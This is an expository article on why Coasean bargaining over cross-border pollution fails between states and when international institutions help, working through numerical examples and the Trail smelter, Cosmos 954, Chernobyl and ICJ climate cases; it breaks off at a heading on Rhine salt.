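# When Coasean bargaining fails between countries, and when institutions are needed

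## Coase's theorem and the case for institutions drawn from it

Coasean bargaining is negotiation between those who cause a harm and those who suffer it, without an authority that orders either side to change. It is named after the British economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if the law is clear about who must pay whom, and if bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will agree on the arrangement that leaves them jointly best off. Economists call this the Coase theorem. Countries constantly harm one another, through smoke, river water and much else, and no government above them can forbid or tax the harm, so a bargain is often the only remedy. Many of these bargains fail. In 1982 the American political scientist Robert Keohane inverted the theorem, using the reasons for failure to argue for international institutions.

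This harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that an action brings to someone who had no part in deciding on it. A factory owner who counts the cost of coal and wages, but not the neighbours' ruined washing, will make too much smoke. In a transboundary externality the source and the victims are in different countries, so no shared government or court decides between them. Before 1960 most economists followed the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou and thought it obvious that the state should tax the smoke, keep the factory away from houses, or make its owner liable, meaning legally obliged to pay for the harm.

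Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this framing hides half of the choice. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor working next door. Stopping the machinery spares the doctor but harms the confectioner, so harm is reciprocal, and the economic task is "to avoid the more serious harm". Many readers found this repellent. The economist William Baumol remarked that on such reasoning a murder victim is always an accessory to the crime. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, a history of the dispute, replies that the theorem is a claim about what the parties will do under either liability rule, not a recommendation that victims should pay. One can accept reciprocity as a description of the harms and still think that polluters ought to pay.

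### A filter between two countries

Suppose a plant in country A earns 60 a year and discharges waste over the border that costs country B 100. A filter would cost 30 a year and end the harm. Suppose also, for now, that each country acts as one person with one budget.

| What the plant does | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharges its waste | 60 | −100 | −40 |
| Closes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a filter, at A's expense | 30 | 0 | 30 |

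Fitting the filter is the best of the three options for the two countries together. If A is liable, it must pay B 100 when the plant discharges, so it loses 40 overall. A earns nothing if it closes the plant and 30 if it fits the filter, so it fits the filter.

If A is instead free to discharge, B faces a loss of 100 and can offer A money to fit the filter. A will accept any payment above 30, the cost of the filter, and B will make any payment below 100, the cost of the damage. They agree on a price in that range, depending on their skill and patience, and A fits the filter again. If B pays 50, A ends with 80 and B with −50, which still adds up to 30. The river is equally clean under either liability rule, but the rule has a large effect on each country's finances, which is reason enough for countries to fight over it.

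In Coase's argument, even a polluter with no duty to pay takes the victim's loss into account, a step that people find hard to believe. Coase explained it with a cattle-raiser whose steers trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. Forgoing a payment leaves him as much worse off as making one of the same size, so he keeps the same number of steers whether or not he is liable.

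The theorem also doesn't guarantee clean water. If B's loss were 20 instead of 100, the best joint outcome would be to let the plant discharge, because a filter costing 30 would prevent a harm of only 20. If A were liable, it would pay B the 20 and keep discharging. If A were not liable, B would offer at most 20 for the filter, and A would refuse.

### Two claims, and what each needs

The example combines two claims that Medema separates. The efficiency claim is that, whoever holds the rights at the start, the parties will reach an outcome in which neither can be made better off without making the other worse off. This requires that somebody holds the rights, that the parties are rational, and that transaction costs are zero. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating, organising payments, and checking and enforcing a deal.

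The stronger invariance claim is that the parties will reach the same outcome, with the same filter and output, whoever holds the rights. For this to hold, a party's wealth must not affect how much it values the contested good. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, cites a proof by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that invariance depends on preferences of the form U = v(q) + m, where q is the amount of the contested good and m is money. In that formula, a clean river is worth v(q) to rich and poor alike. Medema adds that people must also be able to pay what the good is worth to them.

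That last requirement matters between countries. Suppose B is poor and can raise only 20. If A is liable, A fits the filter. If A is free to discharge, B cannot pay A's minimum of 30, and the waste continues. Economists would call the second outcome efficient too, since no deal that B can afford would leave both sides better off, but it is a different outcome. Even without poverty, what people will pay for something differs from what they would accept to give it up. *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe, 1998) reports that surveys on environmental goods have put the second figure at two to nineteen times the first.

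Economists have debated for decades whether even the efficiency claim is true. Much of the debate is about private information, meaning facts that one party knows and the others cannot check. A party that hides its true costs may demand too much and lose the deal. Defenders of the theorem answer that hidden information is itself a transaction cost, so the theorem's assumptions already exclude it. Critics say that this makes the theorem a tautology. Medema and Zerbe largely accept the charge ("So be it") and say that the theorem's relevance is a separate matter. The answer matters little to two countries that share a polluted river, since hidden costs can prevent a deal whatever economists call them.

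Laboratory bargaining has gone better than this might suggest. Medema and Zerbe report that in more than 500 experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman, Matthew Spitzer and their colleagues, the subjects found the efficient outcome 92 percent of the time. One experiment used a real but mild externality, in which the "victim" had to hold a foul-tasting liquid in the mouth for twenty seconds, and the subjects chose the efficient outcome in 38 of 40 trials. But the stakes were small, and the experimenter had handled the hardest part of bargaining by telling the subjects who held the right and staying present while they settled. When later experimenters gave the subjects private information or left contracts imperfectly enforced, bargaining tended to go worse. Medema concludes that the results cast significant doubt on any presumption that people will bargain to an efficient outcome in many real settings.

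The bargaining result fills 14 of the 44 pages in Coase's article, and the name "theorem" came from George Stigler, a Chicago economist, in a 1966 textbook. Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". In a real bargain, the parties must discover whom to deal with, tell them so, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When these costs exceed the gain, no bargain takes place, and the law's initial assignment of rights decides what happens. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) called the theorem a "stepping stone" towards the study of an economy in which transactions cost something. Coase also warned that a market's bad handling of a problem is not enough to justify regulation, because markets, firms and governments are all costly ways of dealing with a harm, and doing nothing is sometimes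 cheaper than any of them.

### When the parties are states

Farmers and cattle-raisers have a court behind them, even if they never use it. The court has established who is liable and will enforce any agreement they sign. Countries have no common court with power over them all, so A can take B's money in return for a promise to run the filter, then later switch it off.

Consent also matters more between countries than within one. A legislature can overrule the plant's owner, but no majority of states can bind a state that refuses. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, compares governments to customers who can always decline to buy. Every deal must therefore leave each government at least as well off as its fallback, meaning what it gets without a deal. If A's fallback is 60, A won't accept less, even if the deal raises the joint total. If the deal alone would leave A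 below 60, B has to make up the difference with a side payment, in money or some other benefit.

The loss of 100 falls on B's fishermen and on the towns that drink from the river, while the payment to A comes out of B's treasury, so none of the negotiators bears the loss themselves. Keohane points out that a side payment on one issue in return for a concession on another always leaves some department of government worse off, and that a department seldom gives way because a rival department invokes the national interest. Otherwise, he takes each government's wish for agreements as given and leaves out domestic politics. This simplifies the argument but excludes much of what stops real bargains.

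In *After Hegemony*, which expands on the earlier article, Keohane (1984) observes that sovereignty works in effect as a liability rule that puts the burden on those who suffer the harm. If the polluter therefore has the right to pollute, the theorem implies that B should buy that right. But Keohane argues that rights between states are fragile, since any sovereign state can overturn them. He therefore rejects the optimistic conclusion that governments will bargain away any harm worth removing and that any remaining discord must come from real conflicts of interest.

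That seems correct. Sovereignty gives A a fallback, but a right is something more, because its owner can sell it and the buyer can then rely on having it. B is sovereign too, and can say that A's waste violates B's territory.

### Keohane's inversion

Keohane began by asking why governments that find it hard to reach a single agreement would take on the larger job of agreeing on an international institution, or regime. An agreement settles a particular matter, as when two governments cut a tariff or one pays the other to fit a filter. A regime is a lasting set of rules and procedures, with or without an organisation, within which states make particular agreements. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar body of trade rules under which governments negotiated tariff cuts, is a regime despite its name.

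Keohane's way in was to ask when a regime would be worthless. He took three conditions from Coase:

- a legal framework that establishes liability for actions, presumably with a government behind it;
- perfect information;
- zero transaction costs, including the costs of organising and of making side payments.

If all three conditions held in world politics, states could make every agreement ad hoc and at no cost, and a regime would add nothing. Regimes can therefore help self-interested states reach agreement only if at least one of the conditions fails.

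The inversion gives only a necessary condition for a regime to be worth having. It does not show that a regime is worth having whenever one of Coase's conditions fails. Keohane says that all three always fail in world politics. If so, the inversion alone cannot distinguish a useful regime from a useless one.

A second test in the same article does that work. Keohane expects regimes only where making agreements one at a time costs more than making them inside a framework plus the cost of building the framework. If a separate agreement costs c, the same agreement inside a regime costs d, and the regime costs F to set up, then n agreements justify the regime when

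nc > F + nd, or n > F / (c − d).

If c is 10, d is 4 and F is 30, the regime produces a net saving from the sixth agreement on. It would not be worth creating for a single filter, but it may be for a river that carries a dozen pollutants past several countries. Keohane calls the number and importance of connected issues in an area "issue density", and he predicts that demand for regimes rises with it. This is also his answer to the puzzle, since states build the framework once and use it many times. He adds that demand does not create supply. Some government has to expect enough benefit for itself to organise the regime, and if none does, a regime that would benefit everyone may never appear.

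A regime can help with each condition that fails, but it can do the least about liability. States will not accept an authority over themselves, so a regime provides what Keohane calls "bits and pieces of law", together with settled expectations about how other states will behave.

A regime can do more to improve the information governments have. Keohane takes three information problems from the economics of market failure. A government that knows less than its partner suspects a bad deal and stays away, like the buyer of a used car. An agreement can encourage carelessness, as insurance does. Some governments sign agreements that they do not intend to keep or cannot keep. A regime that defines cheating and gathers reports makes these problems easier to see.

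The third job of a regime is to change transaction costs. A standing forum and a secretariat make it easier for governments to meet, and general rules save them from renegotiating first principles. Because a regime brings many issues to one table, governments can also more easily find something to give in return for a concession. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane adds that regimes make some deals harder. Under the trade rules, a discriminatory tariff, previously one unfriendly act among many, became a violation that justified retaliation. One drawback, which Keohane noted in the 1982 article, is that grouping some issues together puts others in separate compartments, with separate ministries, and makes trades between the compartments harder.

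When more than two parties bargain, it is uncertain whether lower transaction costs are always better. Suppose any two of three countries can secure 90 by acting together, and all three together can also secure only 90. However the three divide it, some pair gets 60 or less between them and would do better to break away, and the same is true of the next division. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty core. With no transaction costs, coalitions can form and dissolve endlessly, and Keohane accepts from this that transaction costs can be too low as well as too high. Medema and Zerbe side with those, including Coase, who deny that the case refutes the theorem. Whether or not it does, Keohane's practical point still holds that several countries may need rules that make a settlement hard to reopen.

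### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Go back to the filter, with A free to discharge, and spoil one condition at a time.

Take away perfect information first. A knows that the filter costs 30, while B knows only that the cost is somewhere between 30 and 90. A gains by saying 90, and B, aware of this, gains by not believing it; B offers 45, A holds out for 80, and the waste goes on flowing although every price from 30 to 100 would have suited both. (Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that in a wide class of cases no bargaining procedure can rule out such losses.)

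Even if the countries have the information they need, transaction costs can prevent a deal. The filter costs 30 and saves B 100, so the deal is worth 70 to the two countries together. If negotiating, inspecting and enforcing it cost 80, they will not make it. The problem is worse if the harm is split among ten countries that lose 10 each, because none of them would pay the 30 alone and each would rather free ride by letting the others pay.

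When transaction costs are high, the two liability rules also no longer lead to the same outcome. If A were liable and a court could enforce that at low cost, A would fit the filter without negotiating. If B must buy A's consent, the filter depends on a negotiation that costs more than it yields. This is Coase's own point that the law matters once bargaining is costly, and it differs sharply from the version of the theorem in which legal rules make no difference.

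In the last case, liability is unsettled. Each country says the other must pay for the filter and expects to be proved right. B will not offer 50 for something it believes A owes it, and A will not spend 30 on what it regards as B's problem. Together they keep losing 40 a year when they could be gaining 30.

An unassigned right is worse than a right in either side's hands, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that some tribunal might one day rule on the matter. If it rules against A, A fits the filter at its own expense; if it rules for A, the discharge continues. B puts the chance of a ruling against A at q, and A puts the same chance at s. B will then pay no more than 100(1 − q) for a filter today, and A will accept no less than 30(1 − s). They can agree on a price only if

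100(1 − q) ≥ 30(1 − s).

If the law clearly favors A, q and s are both zero, and any price from 30 to 100 is acceptable to both sides. If it clearly favors B, both are one, and A fits the filter without payment. Bargaining can fail when each side is confident that the law favors it. If B puts the chance that the law favors B at 90 percent and A puts it at 10 percent, B will pay at most 10 and A will accept no less than 27. No price satisfies both, even though neither side has lied and bargaining is free.

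The same inequality helps explain why uncertainty over property rights tended to promote efficient bargains in two sets of experiments that Medema cites, one by Rachel Croson and Jason Johnston and the other by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren. If both sides hold the same odds, so that q equals s, the inequality always holds, and knowing the odds also lets each side calculate its fallback. That kind of uncertainty is harmless, so the finding need not count against the need for clear rights. But two governments with no tribunal that must hear their case have nothing to bring their estimates closer together, and each has lawyers who are paid to take an optimistic view of its case.

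They also have reasons to make matters worse while they wait. While the right is unsettled, spending money to strengthen a claim may bring in more than spending it on a filter, and a plant that raises its discharge before the talks begin can ask a higher price for cutting it. A payment also sets a precedent. If B pays for this filter, the next plant owner on A's side of the border learns that he can be paid to cut his waste, and nothing in the deal stops him from building. Economists who defend the theorem reply that rights are not fully assigned if any newcomer can acquire them for free. Medema agrees and concludes that efficiency cannot be guaranteed where entry is open.

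## Who is liable: the Trail smelter, a fallen satellite and Chernobyl

The dispute over the smelter at Trail, British Columbia, is the best-known case of two countries arguing over who must pay for cross-border pollution, and one of the few that ended in a judgment. The smelter stood in a gorge of the Columbia River, seven miles north of Washington State. Its owner, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company, roasted sulphur-rich zinc and lead ores, which gave off sulphur dioxide, a gas that scorches leaves. In the mid-1920s the company built chimneys 409 feet high. According to *The Trail Smelter Case* (Murray, 1972), it meant them to carry the fumes away from the town. High mountains closed the valley to the east and west, so the fumes went south into the United States. The smelter released about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 and nearly 10,000 in 1930, according to the arbitration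 awards, reprinted by the United Nations as *Trail smelter case* (1941).

### The company tries to buy consent

Smelter owners in this valley had already made deals with landowners over smoke. An American smelter at Northport, on the Washington side, had run on and off until 1921. Farmers sued its owners, who then bought "smoke easements" from fifty landowners, covering almost 8,000 acres. A landowner who sells a smoke easement gives up the right to sue over the fumes. *The International Joint Commission and Air Pollution* (Temby and Munton, 2020) describes how Consolidated compensated landowners around Trail and bought farmland on the Canadian side. These deals closely resemble the bargains Coase described. The Northport farmers could go to court, so they had a legal claim that the smelter's owners could buy.

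The same approach failed across the border. J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of it, complained formally in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes had done damage, and offered to buy the farm of anyone affected. Murray notes that this would have cost the company little because land around Northport was cheap. But Washington State barred foreign corporations from owning land, and local officials told Stroh that he could not sell. (The arbitrators later declined to rule on whether the law actually prevented such sales.) For about two years the company paid some farmers for their losses instead. These payments covered only past damage, and the company could not settle the matter permanently because it could not buy land or easements.

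In August 1928 the farmers formed a Citizens' Protective Association, whose members promised not to settle unless a majority of its board agreed in writing. No farmer settled with the company after that. The association could have made a deal easier, because the company could now negotiate with one board instead of dozens of farmers, but the board could also hold out on behalf of all of them. The farmers had already turned down the sums that a University of Idaho scientist, hired by the company, had worked out for them.

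Within one country, the next step would have been a lawsuit. Farmers at Northport could sue the small smelter nearby, but *The Trail Smelter Case Re-examined* (van de Kerkhof 2011) shows that they had no usable court on either side of the border for a claim against the large one upriver. A court in Washington State was unlikely to claim jurisdiction over a company in Canada, and no Canadian court would have enforced its judgment if it had. The courts of British Columbia would have turned the farmers away because they followed an English rule of 1893 that claims over land must be brought where the land lies.

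In *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*, Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) looked for real cases of Coasean bargaining and found that many promising ones ended in court. A major reason was that the parties disagreed over whether the polluter had a right to pollute. The parties at Trail had the same disagreement but no court to take it to, so it went to their governments.

### The governments agree to a tribunal

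The US government raised the matter with Canada in 1927. In August 1928 the two countries referred it to the International Joint Commission, which they had set up by a 1909 treaty to deal with border problems. The commission could investigate and make recommendations, but under the treaty its reports on such questions did not count as decisions. The International Joint Commission (1931), in *Injury to property in the State of Washington*, put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. It also recommended that the company finish three plants to turn sulphur from the fumes into sulphuric acid, and then keep reducing the fumes until they did no damage in the United States. The company expected these plants and a pilot plant already running to capture about 35 percent of the sulphur, and estimated that the whole programme would cost more than $10 million.

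Temby and Munton call the $350,000 a political compromise. The farmers wanted $750,000 and the company wanted to pay little or nothing, so the figure fell close to the middle. The US government rejected it under pressure from Washington State, and almost nothing happened for two years. Emissions dropped to 3,400 tons a month in 1932 because of the acid plants and the Depression, but had doubled by 1935.

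Meanwhile, each side negotiated as though it were clearly in the right. Canada's prime minister, R. B. Bennett, maintained that the fumes had done no damage since January 1932, although instruments had recorded destructive fumes crossing the border at least three times. The company told Bennett that the case was closed because the Americans had refused its money. It would still pay the $350,000, but only if assured that it would face no further complaints about its fumes. President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Bennett in October 1934. When the company still would not move, Roosevelt told his envoy to threaten Canada with the World Court, even though the United States had refused to take part in the court's affairs.

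Roosevelt's pressure helped to break the deadlock. According to Murray, fertilizer helped too. The company had begun to make it from the captured sulphur, and its managers became more cooperative once the product was profitable. Cleaning the fumes no longer looked like a pure loss, so they were less afraid of a judgment that ordered more of it.

On 15 April 1935 the two governments signed a convention. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932. A tribunal of three jurists, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman, would decide whether the smelter had done damage since then, whether it had to stop doing damage, what controls it should operate under, and what it owed. Both governments promised to carry out the decision. They also told the tribunal to apply both international law and the law American courts used in similar cases, which was a large concession by Canada.

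### The awards of 1938 and 1941

In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage between January 1932 and October 1937, $16,000 of it for timber and the rest for farms and other land. It rejected claims for livestock, for property in the town of Northport, and for shopkeepers whose customers had grown poor. It also refused to make Canada pay the cost of the US government's investigations, which American counsel had claimed as damages for a violation of sovereignty.

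The three jurists thought they knew too little to impose permanent controls, so they ordered a trial period under two scientists, each originally named by one of the governments. Temby and Munton give the trial limit as 100 tons a day in the growing season. The scientists and their staff used balloons, aircraft and a new instrument for measuring turbulence to work out how the gas travelled. On calm nights it collected in a layer high above the valley floor. When the morning sun warmed the ground and stirred the air, the layer came down along the whole valley at almost the same time. The company could therefore prevent much of the damage by cutting its output before and just after dawn, and run the plant harder at other hours.

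The final award, of March 1941, used this knowledge to draw up tables of emission limits. (Temby and Munton write that the award made the trial limits permanent, but the tables in the United Nations text set limits by the hour.) The smelter's roasting plants could release from zero to 11 tons of sulphur an hour, depending on the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence. The company also had to respond to readings from a recorder at Columbia Gardens, between the smelter and the border. If it showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two successive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, with an unfavourable wind, the company had to cut emissions by four tons an hour, or stop altogether if the air was still. The American side had proposed something closer to Pigou's tax, a fixed sum due whenever the gas passed a certain concentration for a certain time. The tribunal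 refused, saying it would hamper the smelter more than necessary.

The tribunal found no damage after October 1937, so the company owed nothing more. It also laid down the rule that made the case famous, that no state has "the right to use or permit the use of its ..." in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada was therefore responsible for what a private company did at Trail.

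The tribunal settled liability, which had been missing longest of Coase's conditions. It also provided much information about the fumes, whose path neither side had understood during a decade of argument. But it could do this only because Canada had agreed to let it. According to the 1938 award, Canada had assumed an international responsibility for the damage by signing the convention. The settled right that a bargain needs therefore came from an earlier bargain, and a government that benefits from unclear law can refuse to make that earlier bargain.

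Canada had some reason to agree. Van de Kerkhof points out that American factories in Detroit, Buffalo and Niagara Falls were sending smoke into Canada, so a rule against harmful fumes might one day help Canadians. It did little for them in practice. When Canada complained about Detroit's dirty air, the governments first asked the International Joint Commission to look only at smoke from freighters on the river. A wider inquiry, begun in 1966, found that sources around Detroit emitted about ten times as much sulphur dioxide and dust as those around Windsor, in Canada. The inquiry led to air-quality targets and committees. By van de Kerkhof's account, Trail remains the only private dispute over international environmental damage that two governments have handed to a tribunal of this kind.

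It is less clear that the outcome was efficient in Coase's sense. The $350,000 covered about seven years of damage, or $50,000 a year. Around 1930 the company's vice president claimed that treating the fumes could cost $4,000 a day, or nearly $1.5 million a year. On those figures, the two sides together would have done best if the company had bought out the farmers and kept emitting fumes, as it first tried to do. Both figures can be disputed. The $350,000 left out kinds of loss that the commission thought too remote to judge, and the treatment plants eventually paid for themselves many times over (in 1955 alone their products earned nearly $33 million), though nobody knew in 1931 that they would. The company had also done much of its cleaning before the tribunal ordered any, so the awards don't fully explain the cleaner air.

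National courts have since partly filled this gap by hearing suits against foreign polluters. In 2006 a US appeals court allowed members of the Colville tribes to sue the same smelter, this time over waste dumped in the Columbia River, because the polluted site was in the United States even though the smelter was not. The Canadian government had argued for diplomacy instead. Dutch growers had won a similar right in Europe thirty years earlier, when they sued a French mine over salt in the Rhine.

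### A satellite falls on Canada

In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge and almost empty region. This time Canada was the victim, and unlike the Northport farmers, it had a written rule that settled liability in advance. Both countries had joined the Space Liability Convention of 1972, which makes the state that launches an object absolutely liable for damage on the ground. Canada therefore did not need to prove carelessness, and no one doubted that the satellite was Soviet.

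The search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million. In its *Statement of Claim*, reproduced on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, Canada asked for just over C$6 million under the convention and international law more generally. *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, reports that the government claimed only incremental costs, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest. Talks began only in 1980 and took three sessions. The protocol of 2 April 1981, published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) as *Disintegration of COSMOS 954 over Canadian territory in 1978* (1981), gave Canada C$3 million in full and final settlement. The Soviet Union did not expressly accept liability, and the protocol's articles do not mention the convention.

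So a country with a clear legal right recovered half of a modest claim and about a fifth of its costs. One reason is that states can still dispute the amount owed when liability is clear. The convention defines damage as injury to people and loss of or damage to property, but Canada had spent most of its money finding and removing debris from land where hardly anyone lived. The other reason is that Canada could not count on a binding award. If talks fail for a year, either state can demand a claims commission, but the commission's award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound by it. Suppose Canada expected a commission to recommend the full C$6 million and thought there was an even chance that Moscow would pay. Its claim would then have been worth C$3 million, before accounting for the further years of waiting.

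Canada received payment within about three years, whereas the Trail dispute had taken fifteen. Still, this is weak evidence for the convention, because states had applied its liability rules only once up to 2005, in the Cosmos 954 case, according to the International Trade Centre's summary of the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the wind carried radioactive dust over much of Europe. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later workers set off radiation alarms at a Swedish power station, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Governments across Europe restricted sales of milk, vegetables, lamb and reindeer meat. Sheep on some British hill farms remained under controls until 2012. Governments compensated their own farmers.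 No state presented a formal claim to the Soviet Union or obtained any money from it, although some reserved the right to claim.

The Soviet Union had joined neither of the two treaties on nuclear liability, the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members were in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which was open to all. That left the general duty from the Trail case, and lawyers disagreed over whether a state that had taken reasonable care would still have to pay. Soviet officials also argued that fallout abroad had been too slight to justify Western governments' countermeasures, so those governments had caused their own losses. This argument was self-serving but hard to refute, since neighbouring countries had set very different limits for radioactivity in the same foods. No court could settle the point, because the Soviet Union had not accepted the jurisdiction of the International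 Court of Justice over such claims. Several of the governments with the best claims also had reactors of their own, and could imagine the precedent being used against them.

Membership of the treaties would have given the victims only limited help. Both conventions make the operator of a reactor liable without proof of fault, direct all claims to the operator rather than to builders or suppliers, and require it to carry insurance. Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. In return, the conventions limit how much the operator can owe. The Vienna Convention let a country set this limit as low as $5 million per accident, at the gold value of 1963. The Paris Convention normally capped liability at 15 million units of account, each then worth about a dollar, and a supplementary convention of 1963 added public money to bring the total to 120 million. Belarus,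 then a Soviet republic, received most of the fallout and later estimated its losses over thirty years at $235 billion.

States agreed on a duty to warn each other much faster than they agreed on liability. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. A state whose accident may send dangerous radioactive material over a border must now immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, had issued the year before. On liability, a protocol of 1988 linked the Paris and Vienna systems, but states did not agree to raise the minimum limit under the Vienna Convention to about $400 million until 1997.

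The difference in speed is roughly what a bargaining theorist would expect. A warning is easy to send, every country can imagine needing one, and promising to send it doesn't require admitting fault. A promise to pay for the next Chernobyl could cost a country with reactors more than it can easily estimate, while a country without reactors gives up nothing by demanding it.

### What a party does when it cannot pay

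A limit of $5 million hurts the victims of an accident. It may also make the accident more likely, for a reason the economist Steven Shavell gave in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause, and liability beyond what it can pay does not deter it.

Let x be what an operator spends on care and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, though by less with each extra unit. Let H be the harm. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

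x + p(x)H,

and it lies where −p′(x)H = 1, that is, where the last unit spent on care prevents exactly one unit of expected harm. An operator whose assets W are smaller than H can lose only W. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)W,

and stops where −p′(x)W = 1. Since W is less than H, it reaches that point sooner. It takes the care that would be right if the accident could do no more harm than W. (This assumes that money spent on care does not come out of W itself. If it does, the victims in effect pay for part of the care, and the operator's incentive is less simple.)

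Suppose an accident would cause harm of 1,000 and the operator can choose among three levels of care. The last three columns show the cost of care plus the expected loss, first for everyone together, then for an operator with 200 to lose and for one with 50 to lose.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Everyone (harm of 1,000) | Operator with 200 | Operator with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
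| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Basic | 5 | 4% | 45 | 13 | 7 |
| Full | 20 | 1% | 30 | 22 | 20.5 |

Full care is best for everyone together, but the operator with 200 chooses basic care and the one with 50 takes none. Courts cannot fix this by awarding higher damages. If they doubled the damages to 2,000, each operator would still lose only its 200 or 50, so neither would change its level of care. Moving from basic to full care costs 15 and cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so it pays only for an operator with more than 500 at stake.

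Shavell showed that the problem is milder if the operator owes damages only when it has been careless. Full care then costs 20 and removes the liability. Under strict liability, an operator with 400 would choose basic care, which costs it 21, over full care, which costs 24. Under the negligence rule, basic care still costs it 21 but full care costs only 20, so it would choose full care. The operator with 200 would still choose basic care. The nuclear and space treaties both use strict liability, so victims don't have to fight over fault, but operators have a weaker reason to be careful where the sums at stake are low.

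An inspector enforcing a rule set in advance can order full care, or close the plant, without knowing what the operator owns. Compulsory insurance can also encourage care. An insurer with the whole 1,000 at stake would charge a premium of 100, 40 or 10 depending on the care taken, so full care would have the lowest total cost for the operator, at 30 including the premium. But the insurer has to be able to check the care and to pay for the loss. Private insurers often cannot cover the whole loss from a nuclear accident, and Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a paper on liability for harm done by AI, that states then act as reinsurers of last resort. Whoever writes a rule must know roughly the figures in the table, while liability leaves the choice of care to the operator, who usually knows them better. Economists therefore tend to recommend rules where the possible harm is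 far more than anyone could pay for, and liability where it is not.

States rarely run out of assets in this sense. The Soviet Union, for example, could have paid farmers for their sheep after Chernobyl. Between countries, W in the formula is replaced by the amount the victims can make the polluter pay. That amount was about a fifth of the harm for Cosmos 954, under a treaty written for such accidents, and nothing for Chernobyl.

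A flawed reactor design and a habit of secrecy explain the Chernobyl accident better than the lack of liability to other countries does. The Soviet Union suffered most of the harm, in lives, land and electricity, and any sensible official deciding how much to spend on safety would have counted that loss in full. Claims from abroad would only have added to an already enormous loss. Shavell's argument is strongest where the harm falls mainly on foreigners. A country that expects to pay little for such harm has little reason to prevent it, so its neighbours need it to agree to a safety rule before the plant starts up.

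### The World Court on cross-border harm

In the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, governments extended the Trail rule from fumes to environmental damage of any kind. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, recognised the duty as part of international law in 1996. On 23 July 2025 it applied the duty to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate and the rest of the environment, and they owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. The Court rejected the argument of some high-emitting countries that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their obligations and the consequences of breaching them, according to the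 Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). A country therefore cannot escape the duty by leaving a climate treaty.

The duty is to exercise diligence, so a state breaks it by failing to do what it reasonably can, for instance by leaving its emitters unregulated. Emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself. The Trail tribunal was stricter, requiring the smelter to cause no damage in Washington State. The company could have owed compensation even if it had fully complied with the emission limits in the tribunal's tables.

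A state that breaks the duty may have to make reparation to those it has harmed, according to *ICJ*, an account by Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) for the climate news site Carbon Brief. That can mean restoring what it damaged or, where this is impossible, paying compensation. But the injured state has to show a sufficiently direct and certain "causal nexus" (the Court's phrase, quoted in China Daily) between the wrongful act and the injury.

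How a court would apply that test to the climate is still unclear. The claimant must show that warming caused or worsened a particular flood or drought, and then that a particular state's breach contributed to the warming. The second step is hard because only the unlawful part of a country's emissions counts. Suppose a country is responsible for 5 percent of all emissions, and proper diligence would have avoided a fifth of its own emissions. If harm rises in proportion to emissions, its breach accounts for 1 percent of the loss. A court would have to determine that fraction, and none has done so. The Court did say that such proof is not impossible, and that an injured state can pursue each responsible state separately.

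Even simple cases have yielded little money. In 2018 the Court awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time, after Nicaragua had dug channels through a wetland in Costa Rica. One state had done the damage, in one place, and the Court had already found Nicaragua responsible. Costa Rica asked for about $6.7 million and received about $379,000.

The other open matter is consent. An advisory opinion is not binding, and a state that wants money has to bring a case, which the Court can hear only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction through a treaty or a standing declaration. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who include the largest emitters, only the United Kingdom has such a declaration in force, and it comes with reservations. The opinion may still influence negotiations, since governments should disagree less about what the law requires when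 they have the same unanimous text. It does much less to change what an island state could expect to collect for a lost coastline if talks fail, because in most cases the largest emitters would first have to agree to be sued.

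## Salt in the Rhine: four countries, one main polluter and decades of bargaining

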